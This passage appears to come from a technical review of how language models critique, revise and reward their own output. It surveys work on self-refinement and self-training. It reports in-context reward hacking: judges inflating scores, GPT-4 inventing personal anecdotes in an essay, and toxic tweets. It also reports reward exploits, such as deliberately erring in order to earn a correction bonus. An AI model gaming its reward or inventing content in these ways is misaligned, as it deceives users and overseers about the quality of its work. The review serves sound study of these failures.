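Pan and colleagues then hired 23 human graders, all native English speakers with a humanities degree or a job teaching the humanities. Three of them graded each essay using the judge's marking guide. No grader saw two essays from the same sequence, so none could compare a revision with the version before it. An offline judge, using the same model and instructions as the original judge, also graded the essays. It graded each essay separately, without the conversation in its context, and its scores never reached the writer.

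With GPT-3.5, the judge inside the loop and the human graders gave the original essays similar scores. Over later rounds, the judge's scores rose and then levelled off at a high value, while the human scores stalled, then fell in the last round. Pan and colleagues call this in-context reward hacking, reward hacking that develops within a conversation without any change to the weights.

Of the items in the marking guide, the two sets of scores agreed well only on grammar and punctuation, where both kept rising. On style, depth and detail, the human graders saw improvement for one round at most, and on some items a decline towards the end. This is roughly what one would expect if the model can recognise a grammatical sentence but has only a vague idea of what makes a reflection deep.

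The paper prints two revision sequences in full. In the GPT-3.5 example, a student describes leading a school choral speaking team, and the later drafts mostly add general sentences about leadership to the end. At one point the judge suggested no changes, and the writer returned the essay word for word. The judge then lowered the identical text's scores from 9 to 7 for detail and from 9 to 8 for depth, so the self-scores are evidently quite noisy.

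The GPT-4 example begins as a list of advice about happiness. The judge asked for personal anecdotes, so the writer invented a hard semester at college and, a round later, a cheerful friend named Lisa. An applicant who submitted that essay would be lying about their life. The judge could see the earlier drafts, which contained neither anecdote, but it raised the depth score from 7 to 9 and then to 10.

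### Shared history and the stronger model

The four versions of the loop let each role see either one or three past rounds. With GPT-3.5, the gap between the judge and the human graders depended on whether the two roles saw the same amount:

| | Writer saw 1 past round | Writer saw 3 past rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Judge saw 1 past round | Clear gap | No significant gap |
| Judge saw 3 past rounds | No significant gap | Largest gap |

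The amount of text alone can't explain this pattern, because the mixed versions contain more history than the version that gives both roles one round. Pan and colleagues suggest that as the shared conversation grows, the instructions that distinguish the two roles make up less and less of the model's input, and the model comes to misread the marking guide in the same way in both roles.

The evidence for this is fairly weak. Each cell of the table is based on 23 sequences, so a gap may be real even if it isn't statistically significant. A stronger test would compare the sizes of the gaps directly.

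The second factor was the model. GPT-4's scores were also too high, but both its scores and the human scores rose for its later essays. This might mean that stronger models are safer in such loops, although two models are too few to establish a trend. In *Honesty to Subterfuge* (McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues, 2024), the more capable models learned to game the task more often, but they were reflecting on an external reward instead of a self-score.

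The offline judge is evidence against the simple form of Pan and colleagues' explanation, that the scores rose because the writer and judge share the same errors. It had the same weights and marking guide and graded the same essays, but its scores stayed close to the human scores. If shared weights were enough to make a judge overrate these essays, the offline judge should have overrated them too.

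The judge inside the loop was also given the conversation, including its own earlier advice and the writer's revisions following that advice. This might have led it to give a higher grade whether or not the essay was any better. But this can't be the full explanation either, because no significant gap appeared when the judge was given three rounds of conversation and the writer was given one. Shared weights may matter only when the writer and judge also share the same history. Testing this would require repeating the experiment with one model writing and a different one judging, which Pan and colleagues did not do.

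### Self-scores over ten rounds

In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) followed six models through up to ten rounds of revision in translation, constrained writing and mathematics. At each step, the model received only the latest draft or feedback. The loop kept a revision only if the model scored it higher than the current draft.

Grade inflation grew over the rounds in all three tasks. For most of the translations, an automatic measure of similarity to a correct translation stood in for true quality. Xu and colleagues also had a graduate student grade 50 translations from Yoruba to English per model, before and after the ten rounds. The scale runs from −25 to 0, where 0 is a perfect translation:

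| Model | Self-score before | Self-score after | Human score before | Human score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | −6.92 | −0.52 | −15.0 | −15.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | −2.61 | −0.03 | −22.2 | −21.9 |
| Gemini | −8.92 | −0.72 | −17.3 | −18.3 |

All three models ended up grading their translations as nearly perfect, although the translations had not improved. One source sentence was about four-month-old mice that were no longer diabetic, but GPT-4 wrote that four rats without diabetes had developed diabetes. Over two revisions it changed little besides the opening word and the final verb, yet it raised its own score from −11 to a perfect 0. The human score stayed at −11.

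The rule for keeping revisions would inflate scores even with an unbiased judge. Suppose that every draft has the same true quality $q$, and that the self-score is $s_t = q + e_t$, where the errors $e_t$ are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. A loop that keeps a draft only when its score is a new high ends with the highest of all the scores, so the expected inflation after $T$ revisions is

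$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max(e_0, e_1, \dots, e_T)\right].$$

This comes to about $0.56\sigma$ after one revision and $1.59\sigma$ after ten. The self-score rises whenever the judge mistakenly overrates a revision, and it never falls back. The translation experiment had another problem besides noise, since GPT-4's self-scores were already about 8 points too high on its first drafts. Xu and colleagues saw the same growth when a model picked the best of up to 32 samples by self-score.

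The selection rule may also explain an apparent conflict with the essay experiment. The judge in the translation loop graded one draft at a time, much like the offline essay judge, yet its scores were far from the human ones. The translation loop selected drafts by the score under study, whereas the offline essay judge had no influence on which essays survived. The translation models were also poor at Yoruba, and a model that can't translate a sentence will often miss errors in its translation. Grading in a fresh session is therefore a sensible precaution, but it protects a developer only if the loop doesn't also select on that grade and the model is competent in the subject.

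The translations by GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini scored higher on an automatic measure of fluency after each round of revision, but they were still bad.

When Xu and colleagues replaced the self-feedback with feedback from a model that had access to a correct translation, the quality of the translations rose as well. This feedback gave only the place, type and severity of each error, so the writing model still had to produce the right wording. GPT-4 used it to get the sentence about the mice nearly right in two revisions. Larger models were also somewhat less prone to inflation. Among three sizes of Llama 2, inflation levelled off after the fifth round in the largest and kept growing in the other two.

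### Harm that the score leaves out

Another 2024 paper, *Feedback Loops with Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*, by Alexander Pan and colleagues, studied a different failure. In an experiment summarised in the paper, a model repeatedly revised tweets to make them more engaging to a simulated audience. The tweets became more engaging and also more toxic.

Here the self-score may be accurate. The loop raised engagement, as intended, but damaged something that nobody had included in the goal. Comparing the self-score with a human score for engagement would not reveal this damage. A developer has to anticipate side effects and measure them separately, which is harder than auditing a score because the list of possible harms is open-ended.

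### Newer models

The closest test with a current model is *Vibe Patenting* (Koike-Akino, Blaykhman and colleagues, 2026), in which GPT-5.6 drafted patents from scientific reports. A separately invoked judge, which saw only the draft, graded each one from 1 to 10 and recommended changes. Over four rounds at the lowest reasoning setting, the average score rose from 5.43 to 6.71. When the model revised without the judge's report, the score still reached 6.33, so about 70% of the gain didn't depend on the feedback.

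A patent attorney then graded 22 of the drafts, and the judge's scores were on average 1.85 points higher than the attorney's. The comparison doesn't show whether this excess stayed the same in every round, in which case the gains are real, or grew, in which case some of them are not. The judge's scores for the figures followed the attorney's closely, with a correlation of 0.83. For the strength of the claims, the part of a patent that defines what it protects, the judge's average was almost exactly right, but the correlation was only 0.10. Since the judge's scores did not distinguish stronger claims from weaker ones, there is little reason to expect a writer that follows its advice on claims to improve them.

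Evidence on whether a fresh session helps a newer model is mixed. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs, documents and scripts, and asked Claude Opus 4.6 to find them. Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of complaints that were correct. A review in a fresh session scored 28.6%, compared with 21.7% for a second review in the original session and 27.1% for a single review in the original session. The difference between the fresh-session review and the single review was not significant. Song had first reported that the fresh session had a clear advantage over the single review, but withdrew that claim after excluding a run whose records could not be verified.

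Other results are consistent with this. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) found that removing the earlier dialogue did not reliably improve the final result of revision. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found no clear change in current models' self-preference as medical conversations gained more turns. None of these studies repeats the essay design, so the effect of shared history may be real but specific to GPT-3.5.

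In-context reward hacking in general persists. *COBALT* (2026) reports a considerable amount of it in the latest models when some of the tests they receive as feedback on their programs are wrong.

### When prompted revision helps

For tasks with right and wrong answers, a short calculation shows where repeated revision leads. As before, let $r$ be the share of wrong answers that a revision fixes and $h$ the share of right answers that it spoils. If both stay constant and the model sees only its latest answer, accuracy after each round is

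$$a_{t+1} = a_t(1-h) + (1-a_t)\,r,$$

and over many rounds it approaches

$$a^* = \frac{r}{r+h}.$$

*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) derives this result for a single question. The limit $a^*$ does not depend on the starting accuracy, so a model that starts above $a^*$ gets worse and one that starts below it gets better. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, which corrected 27% of its wrong answers and changed 2.5% of its right answers to wrong ones, would settle at about 91.5%, slightly below its initial 92.5%.

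The distance to $a^*$ shrinks by a factor of $1-r-h$ per round, so most of the benefit comes early. Self-Refine's scores on the constrained-writing task fit this pattern, rising from 29.0 to 40.3, 46.7 and 49.7, with each gain about half the one before. *From Harm to Help* (2025) found clear gains in mathematics that levelled off by the second or third round. Its results on open-ended tasks were mixed, and its smaller models stayed flat or got worse.

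The strongest positive example comes from hard mathematics. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang (2025) built a loop of checking and revising entirely from prompts. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad with each of three models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5. The same models had scored between 21.4% and 38.1% when the best of 32 attempts was chosen, so extra attempts alone do not explain the result. Proofs suit this kind of loop because a checker can go through them line by line and identify the step that fails.

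On a broader range of tasks, the gains are small unless someone tells the model what is wrong. In *RefineBench*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including law and the humanities. Each problem had a checklist of about ten yes-or-no items, and an answer passed only if it met all of them. After five turns of unaided revision, the models' pass rates changed by between −2.5 and +2.6 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, went from 29.5% to 31.3%. Law was a partial exception, with a gain of 7.8 points for Claude Opus 4.1.

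The models could revise well enough once they knew what to look for. When Lee and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Pro the full checklist, without saying which items it had missed, its pass rate reached 75.8%. When they told Claude Opus 4.1 exactly which items it had failed, its pass rate rose from 18.7% to 98.4%. These figures somewhat overstate how well the models revise, because the same checklist was used to guide the revisions and grade them. Still, a developer who can write down the criteria in advance will probably gain more from doing so than from adding rounds of revision.

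Bad feedback can be worse than none. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) had a model revise answers that had to satisfy a list of constraints, and a program counted how many each answer met. The first drafts met 84%. After feedback from a judge that had not seen the task, this fell to 70%, and each further round made it worse. Telling the model to revise without feedback raised the score from 84% to 87%, and giving it an exact list of the failures raised it to 90%. A judge that saw the user's request but not the constraints did nearly as much damage as one that saw neither. The judge therefore needs to see the full task, even if hiding the earlier conversation from it may help.

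## Training on the model's own critiques and revisions

A developer who wants the improvement to outlast the conversation can train the model on what the loop produces. The raw material is a draft $y_0$, a critique $c$ and a revision $y_1$, which one model writes in response to a request $x$. The developer has to decide which part of this sequence the model should learn to write, because each choice teaches something different:

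| The model learns to write | When it sees | What this teaches |
|---|---|---|
| The revision $y_1$ | The request | Giving the improved answer straight away |
| The critique $c$ | The request and the draft | Judging an answer |
| The revision $y_1$ | The request, the draft and often the critique | Repairing an answer |
| The whole sequence | The request | Drafting, criticising and repairing in one go |

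Training on the whole sequence also teaches the model to write the flawed drafts, unless the developer leaves them out of the loss.

Some methods combine several training targets. *Self-Distillation Zero* (2026) trains one model both to answer from scratch and to revise an attempt after being told whether it was correct. After this training, the model often started revising within its first answers, which became extremely long. A second phase trains the model to give first answers that match what it writes as a reviser. In *CriticGen* (2026), one model scores an answer, diagnoses its weaknesses, suggests a change and rewrites it, all under the same rubric.

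The developer also has to decide which sequences to keep. With an answer key, the developer can keep only the revisions that turned a wrong answer into a right one. If there is no key, developers usually filter by the model's own grades. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of filter to single steps of reasoning, where the model compares candidate steps and trains on its own preferences.

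### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to train an assistant to decline harmful requests and explain why, without people having to label any answers as harmful. They started with a model that had been trained on human feedback only to be helpful, and gave it prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. The model answered, criticised its answer using a written principle, and rewrote it. Each prompt went through four rounds, each with one of 16 principles chosen at random, and the researchers kept every revision. The model sometimes wrote a critique when it should have written a revision, so they added worked examples of both to the prompts.

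Bai and colleagues ran four rounds of critique and revision on answers to 182,831 prompts. People had written 42,496 of the prompts, and a language model had written the rest. The researchers then fine-tuned a model on the revisions from every round, mixed with ordinary helpful answers. They left the critiques out, so the model learned to give answers like the revisions immediately.

Bai and colleagues read samples from their 52-billion-parameter model and found that its critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but its revisions were generally less harmful than the original responses. The poor critiques probably did little damage because the request to revise already named the kinds of harm to remove. Writing a critique first helped small models but made little difference for large ones. Bai and colleagues also scored the revisions with a preference model trained on human comparisons,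 and found that harmlessness rose with each revision and helpfulness fell.

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt, and a feedback model chose the less harmful one according to a principle. A preference model learned from these choices and from 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness. Reinforcement learning then trained the assistant to write answers that the preference model scored highly. Crowdworkers rated the resulting model less harmful than both the first-stage model and models trained on human labels for harm.

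Constitutional AI is only partly a same-model loop. In the first stage, one helpful model wrote the drafts, critiques and revisions, but the fine-tuning started from a pretrained model, so the critic's weights didn't change. In the second stage, the assistant, the feedback model and the preference model all had separate weights. The assistant couldn't raise its score by changing the judge, but it could exploit the judge's errors. With too much training, it became overly harsh, or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to hostile prompts.

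### Why the model stops revising

The goal of Constitutional AI was better first answers, so it didn't matter whether the trained model could still revise. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) wanted to teach revision itself, and first tested whether imitation was enough. They had Gemini 1.5 Flash answer problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions, then told it there might be an error and asked it to try again. The model wrote no separate critique.

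Kumar and colleagues built training data from these attempts in two ways. One method, called STaR, kept only the sequences in which the model had corrected a wrong answer. The other paired wrong answers with right answers to the same problem. They also tried adding examples in which both attempts were right, to teach the model to leave right answers alone. The table compares the results with those of SCoRe, the method they later developed. The last two columns are shares of all problems.

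| Training | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Fixed | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Successful corrections (STaR) | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| STaR plus right-to-right examples | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Wrong–right pairs | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Wrong–right pairs plus right-to-right examples | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
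| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

Training only on successful corrections made the model change more right answers to wrong ones, presumably because every first attempt in that data was wrong. When the data also included examples in which both attempts were right, the model no longer corrected wrong answers or spoiled right ones.

Part of the problem is that the drafts in the training data came from the model before training, and the trained model makes different mistakes. Kumar and colleagues found that the model trained on wrong–right pairs kept getting better at correcting a fixed set of old drafts while getting worse at correcting its own new ones. Similarly, a model trained on wrong–right pairs repaired 59.8% of a stored set of faulty programs, close to SCoRe's 60.6%, but its accuracy fell from 56.1% to 54.3% when it revised programs it had just written.

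A developer can reduce this mismatch by collecting new errors throughout training. *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026) does this for mathematical proofs by turning the model's recent failures into repair tasks.

Reinforcement learning always trains on the model's current drafts, but that isn't always enough to teach the model to correct them. When Kumar and colleagues rewarded only the second attempt, both attempts improved together and the difference between them did not grow. The model had learned to give its best answer first and leave it unchanged.

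The reward gave the model no incentive to revise its first draft rather than copy it. A correct final answer earns 1 whether the model fixed a wrong draft or copied a right one. The model can learn to answer the training problems directly, so both strategies can earn full marks on them. Their scores differ only on new problems where the first draft is wrong, because a model that copies its draft cannot correct the mistake.

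### Rewarding improvement between attempts

SCoRe makes copying less attractive by training in two stages. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be 1 if the first and second attempts are right, and 0 otherwise. Stage I rewards only the second attempt and holds the first one close to the starting model with a strong KL penalty:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[r_2 - \beta_2\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\right)\right].$$

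Since the model can barely change its first drafts, it has to earn more by revising them better. Stage II rewards both attempts and adds a bonus for improvement. Apart from a lighter KL penalty, the total is

$$R = r_1 + r_2 + \alpha\,(r_2 - r_1),$$

where $\alpha$ is a constant, ideally larger than 1. Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, set it to 10 when they rebuilt SCoRe on open models. At that value, two right answers earn 2, a successful correction earns 11, two wrong answers earn 0, and spoiling a right answer costs 9.

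With these numbers, a model could gain by making a mistake on purpose and then fixing it, if the first attempt gets credit for the total. SCoRe's results show little sign of this exploit. First attempts improved by 7.4 points on MATH and fell by 1.3 points, or two problems, on HumanEval, a programming test. But Abbasloo and Cheng, who use a different reward that also rewards corrections, report having seen the exploit in their own code.

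After SCoRe training, the model got 64.4% of MATH problems right on its second attempt, 11.8 points more than it got on its first attempt before the training. Better first attempts account for 7.4 of those points and revision for 4.4. When revising, the model corrected 14.5% of its wrong answers and made about 2.3% of its right answers wrong. The first rate is roughly 6 times the second, and revision helps a model that is 60% accurate if it is more than 1.5 times the second. On HumanEval, with Gemini 1.0 Pro, revision raised accuracy from 52.4% to 64.6%.

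Both stages contributed to the gain from revising MATH answers, which fell from 4.4 points to 2.2 without Stage I and to 2.6 without the bonus. Training only for a good single answer gave the most accurate first attempts, at 61.8%, but accuracy fell to 59.4% on the second attempt.

Kumar and colleagues also compared revision with majority voting, a comparison that many studies of revision omit. With 32 solutions per problem, majority voting gained 7.4 points when all the solutions were independent and 10.5 points when half were revisions of the other half.

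SCoRe used an answer key to compute rewards throughout training, so the reward never depended on the model's own verdicts. The model also gave no explicit verdicts, so its accuracy as a grader can't be measured directly. The closest measures are the shares of answers it changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong, but correcting an answer requires both noticing the error and knowing how to fix it.

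### DeepSeekMath-V2

A key of final answers is little help in grading proofs, because every step has to be valid. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier to judge proofs, then used it to train a generator that also assesses its own work.

They collected 17,503 contest problems that ask for proofs and had an earlier DeepSeek model attempt them. Mathematicians scored a sample of the proofs: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. The verifier reads a problem and a proof, lists any flaws, and gives a score $\hat{s}$. If the mathematicians' score is $s$ and the verifier has followed the required format, its reward is

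$$1 - |\hat{s} - s|.$$

This reward has a loophole because a verifier can give a bad proof the correct low score while listing flaws that don't exist. A generator that follows its advice will then repair the wrong thing. To prevent this, mathematicians also graded the verifier's analyses, and Shao and colleagues trained a meta-verifier on those grades to check whether the listed flaws exist and justify the score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade.

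The average grade for the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on held-out proofs, and the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier supplied both the reward and the final grades, so some of the increase may come from analyses that exploit its errors.

The generator starts as a copy of the verifier's weights. Even so, when Shao and colleagues asked a generator to write a proof and assess it in one response, it tended to claim success when the verifier could easily find flaws. They therefore rewarded accurate self-assessment. Let $s$ now be the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ the generator's self-score, and $m$ the meta-verification grade for its written assessment. Provided the format is correct, the reward is

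$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,\left(1 - |s' - s|\right)m.$$

When $m = 1$, a good proof with an accurate self-score gets a reward of 1. A failed proof gets 0.24 if the generator reports the failure and 0 if it reports success. The generator therefore gets some reward for reporting a failure, but much more for finding and fixing the flaws before it finishes.

This formula treats agreement with the verifier as honesty, so the reward can't make the generator's grades of its own proofs more accurate than the verifier's. If the verifier wrongly gives a flawed proof a 1, the generator can earn the full reward by also giving it a 1, but earns only 0.76 by giving it a 0.

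As the generator improves, its errors become harder to find, and the verifier needs new examples. Shao and colleagues automated the labelling by spending more compute on each proof:

1. The verifier analyses the proof many times.
2. For each analysis that reports a flaw, several meta-verification checks vote on whether the flaw is real.
3. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score survive the vote, that score becomes the label.
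4. If no analysis finds a real flaw, the label is 1. Unclear cases go to human experts or are thrown out.

This process completely replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training, and Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with experts' judgments.

Repeated checking works well against flaws that the verifier sometimes detects. If one analysis has a 10% chance of catching a flaw, 64 independent analyses all miss it only about 0.1% of the time. But if every analysis has no chance of catching the flaw, extra analyses don't help, and the flawed proof enters the training data with a perfect score.

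Shao and colleagues train the verifier first, then train a copy of it as the generator. Because the two have separate weights within a round, training the generator can't change the verifier that scores it. The next round's verifier starts from a model trained to both verify and generate, so errors can carry over from one round to the next.

For the hardest contests, the finished generator both wrote and graded the proofs. It started with 64 proofs per problem, analysed each one 64 times, and revised the best of them until a proof passed all 64 checks or it had completed 16 rounds. Human experts then graded the top-scoring proofs. The model solved five of six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. When it didn't fully solve a problem, it typically identified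 the real flaws in its proofs.

Those expert grades are the strongest evidence that the method works. The model's own verifier did the grading for other results, including a comparison in which DeepSeekMath-V2 outscored GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 in-house problems, and a test on olympiad problems in which proof scores rose as the model had more chances to revise.

The paper offers little evidence about which parts of the method mattered. Shao and colleagues isolate the effect of only one change, adding the meta-verifier, and they report no experiment without the reward for self-assessment. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* tested a similar meta-verification reward on a much smaller model and found little effect. That test used problems with final answers, and it used GPT-5.2 instead of a purpose-trained meta-verifier, so it isn't conclusive.

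### Training and measuring the critic

*Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* relies on errors being easier to find with the correct solution at hand. One copy of the model sees the correct solution and criticises an answer. Another copy learns to produce the same critique without seeing the solution. In the main experiments, the judge and the generator start as separate copies of Qwen3-8B.

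On hard mathematics problems, the generator reached 27.4% accuracy after up to 20 revisions with the trained judge, compared with 20.6% with an untrained one. Out-of-date data was again a problem. Training the judge on stored critiques from the better-informed copy gave no gain, but training it on critiques it had sampled itself worked.

The researchers measured the judge separately from the final answers. When the trained and untrained judges accepted the same share of solutions, the ones the trained judge accepted were about three to five times as likely to be right as the ones the untrained judge accepted. To isolate the value of the written critiques, they replaced the judge's verdicts with correct ones. The untrained judge's critiques then added 5.2 points over only telling the generator that it was wrong, and the trained judge's critiques added another 3.2.

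The generator that criticises its own work reached 39.4% after 20 rounds of revision, compared with 30.4% without this training and 43.3% with the separately trained judge. Its reward still came from checking final answers.

*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* trains a model only to judge its own solutions, half of them right and half wrong. The model earns a reward when its verdict matches the answer key. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 38.4% of test problems and used about a quarter as many tokens as one trained to solve problems, which solved 38.9%.

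The paper also reports how accurately the models judged another model's solutions. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, training on verdicts raised accuracy from 45.6% to 62.3%, while training on answers left it at 46.0%. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the two kinds of training gave similar accuracy, at 69.5% and 68.8%. Training on answers may therefore improve judging more in larger models, although another model's solutions are a poor test of blind spots shared by a model's writing and grading.

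The critic's quality is harder to judge in *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026), which had models criticise their own answers, kept the critiques that were correct according to an answer key, and trained the models on those critiques alone. A 7-billion-parameter model's average score on four tests rose from 58.5% to 61.7%, compared with 59.1% when it trained on its own correct answers instead. A 1.5-billion-parameter model gained only half a point. Further training with rewards from an outside judge, such as GPT-4o, raised the larger model's score to 65.1%.

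Wang and colleagues measured reflection by counting words that signal it and calculating what share of them appeared in correct answers. If every answer contained the same number of such words, this measure would equal the share of answers that were correct. The measure doesn't show whether the model's critiques became more accurate.

To reward critiques directly, a developer has to define what makes a critique good. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) compares three rewards for tasks without an answer key. The first is based on the critique alone, for instance on whether it is specific and faithful, so it can reward a polished critique that leads to no improvement. The second is based only on whether the revision is better than the draft, so it can reward a bad critique when the writer would have improved anyway, as probably happened in Constitutional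 AI. The third is based on whether the critique identified a real weakness in the draft and the revision then fixed it. All three rely on a judge, so the judge's errors can still distort the reward.

### Learning when to reject a critique

A critique can also be wrong, and a model that accepts every critique will replace correct answers with wrong ones. *ReCrit* (2026) therefore bases its reward on how the answer changes after criticism, and reports good corrections separately from cases where the model gave in to bad advice. On science questions, accuracy after criticism rose from 38.15% to 51.49% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, while the best competing method reached 41.71%. These results measure how the model responds to criticism more than how well it criticises.

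Abbasloo and Cheng report the most detailed measurements. In their method, Self-Disagreement, one model answers a question, argues against its answer, judges whether the opposing answer is right, and answers again. An answer key determines the rewards for the first answer, the judgment, and the final answer. The opposing argument earns no reward and isn't trained on, so the model can't learn to make its objections easier to dismiss.

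To measure judgment separately from problem-solving, Abbasloo and Cheng gave each version of Qwen3-8B the same first answers and the same objections from 17 models. They then counted how often it kept a right answer against a wrong objection, and how often it accepted a right objection to a wrong answer:

| Training | Kept right answers | Accepted right objections | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.4% | 84.0% | 68.7% |
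| SCoRe | 49.6% | 88.3% | 68.9% |
| Self-Disagreement, ruling unrewarded | 83.2% | 65.9% | 74.6% |
| Self-Disagreement | 89.4% | 58.3% | 73.8% |

SCoRe, which never shows the model an opposing argument, left the average almost unchanged. Self-Disagreement improved it by about 5 points, but also made the model keep its answers much more often, so it rejected over 40% of the valid objections. Rewarding the ruling made the model keep its answers more often without raising the average. With Gemma-2 9B, the average rose much more, from 59.0% to 76.2%.

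The opposing arguments could come from the model being trained instead of a stronger one. On nine public benchmarks, Qwen3-8B's accuracy after the exchange rose by 5.9 points when it argued with itself in training, and by 5.1 points when the larger Qwen3-14B supplied the objections.

Most of this gain came from the model no longer changing right answers to wrong ones. Before training, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on those benchmarks fell from 53.3% to 50.0% after it criticized its own answers. After training, accuracy went from 55.6% to 55.9%, so self-criticism now improved accuracy only slightly instead of lowering it.

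## Training on the model's own scores

In SCoRe and DeepSeekMath-V2, the reward came from an answer key or from a verifier with its own weights. Many tasks have neither, and the easiest substitute to get is the grade the model gives its own answer. The best-known method for training on such grades is the self-rewarding loop from 2024, and much of the later work is an attempt to fix one of its problems.

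### The self-rewarding loop

Yuan and colleagues started with Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta. They first fine-tuned it on 3,200 answers written by people, to teach it to answer, and on 1,630 worked examples of grading, to teach it to judge. Each round of self-training then had five steps:

1. A fixed model, Llama 2-Chat, wrote new requests in the style of the human ones.
2. The model in training wrote four answers to each request.
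3. The same model graded every answer three times on a five-point scale, and the loop averaged the grades. The marking guide gave one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise.
4. The answers with the highest and lowest grades became a preference pair. If their grades were equal, the loop discarded the pair.
5. DPO trained the model on the pairs, and the new model started the next round.

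The first round produced 3,964 pairs and the second 6,942. All the grading in a round finishes before training starts, so the model can't raise its scores in that round by becoming a more lenient judge. Loops that reward the model directly for a high self-grade lack this protection.

The method relied on more human data than the 3,200 answers. The examples of grading came from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations in which people had ranked several answers to each request. A model wrote the grades and the reasons for them, but Yuan and colleagues kept only those that put the answers in the same order as the human rankings. Llama 2-Chat, which wrote the new requests, had been trained on more than a million human annotations. The method also used an outside model, Claude 2, to compare saved versions during training and decide when to stop.

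### What the first results showed

GPT-4 graded most of the results. On 256 test requests, the model from the first round of self-training beat its predecessor in 55.5% of comparisons and lost 11.7%. The second-round model improved on the first by a similar margin, winning 47.7% and losing 12.5%. On AlpacaEval 2, where a GPT-4 model compares answers to 805 everyday requests with those of GPT-4 Turbo, the win rate rose from 9.94% before self-training to 15.38% after the first round and 20.44% after the second. Yuan and colleagues also compared answers to 50 requests themselves, without knowing which model wrote each, and saw the same trend.

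Over the same two rounds, the average answer grew from 1,092 to 2,552 characters. Graders tend to favour longer answers, so length may explain part of the gain, as Yuan and colleagues acknowledge. Although graders liked the model's answers better, its accuracy fell on tests with answer keys, from 60.27% to 57.70% on GSM8K and from 57.51% to 53.13% on a set of hard science questions. The training requests had little to do with either test, so a small decline isn't surprising.

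Most of the improvement in judging came from the human rankings. Before training on examples of grading, the model's choices matched people's on 65.1% of answer pairs. Training on those examples raised this to 78.7%, and two rounds of self-training added only 3 more points. People also wrote the answers in this test, so it can't show whether the model got better at detecting its own mistakes.

A later experiment makes the effect of length easier to see. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, ran the loop on Mistral-7B-Instruct and reported both the ordinary win rate on AlpacaEval 2 and a length-controlled one, which estimates how often the model would win if its answers were no longer than its opponent's:

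| Rounds of self-training | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.14% | 23.52% | 1,549 |
| 1 | 26.09% | 26.74% | 1,916 |
| 2 | 27.20% | 24.82% | 2,446 |
| 3 | 28.44% | 24.01% | 2,871 |

After the first round, the ordinary win rate kept rising, so a developer who looked only at that measure would have continued training. But the length-controlled win rate fell almost back to its starting value.

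### Training the judge as well

The original loop does not train the model specifically to judge after the seed examples. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) adds a third role, the meta-judge, which the same model plays under another prompt. The meta-judge compares two gradings of the same answer and picks the one that follows the marking guide more accurately.

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and gave it the same human-ranked grading examples. In each round, the model wrote seven answers to each request and graded each answer 11 times. For each request, the researchers took the answer whose grades varied most and had the meta-judge compare its gradings in pairs, in both orders. They used the results to give each grading a rating, much like a chess player's. They then paired the best grading with the worst, and used DPO to train the model's grading on these pairs and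 its writing on pairs of answers.

The method also controls length. If $S_{\max}$ and $S_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest average grades for a request, every answer that scores at least

$$(1-\rho)\,S_{\max} + \rho\,S_{\min}$$

counts as equally good, and the shortest of them becomes the winner. The loser is the longest answer in a similar band at the bottom. With grades from 3 to 5 and $\rho = 0.4$, any answer that scores 4.2 or more can win.

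The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 22.9% to 39.4%. The grading examples alone had raised it to 25.5%. To isolate the meta-judge, the researchers also ran the older loop with the same length control:

| Rounds of self-training | Without the meta-judge | With the meta-judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.47% | 25.47% |
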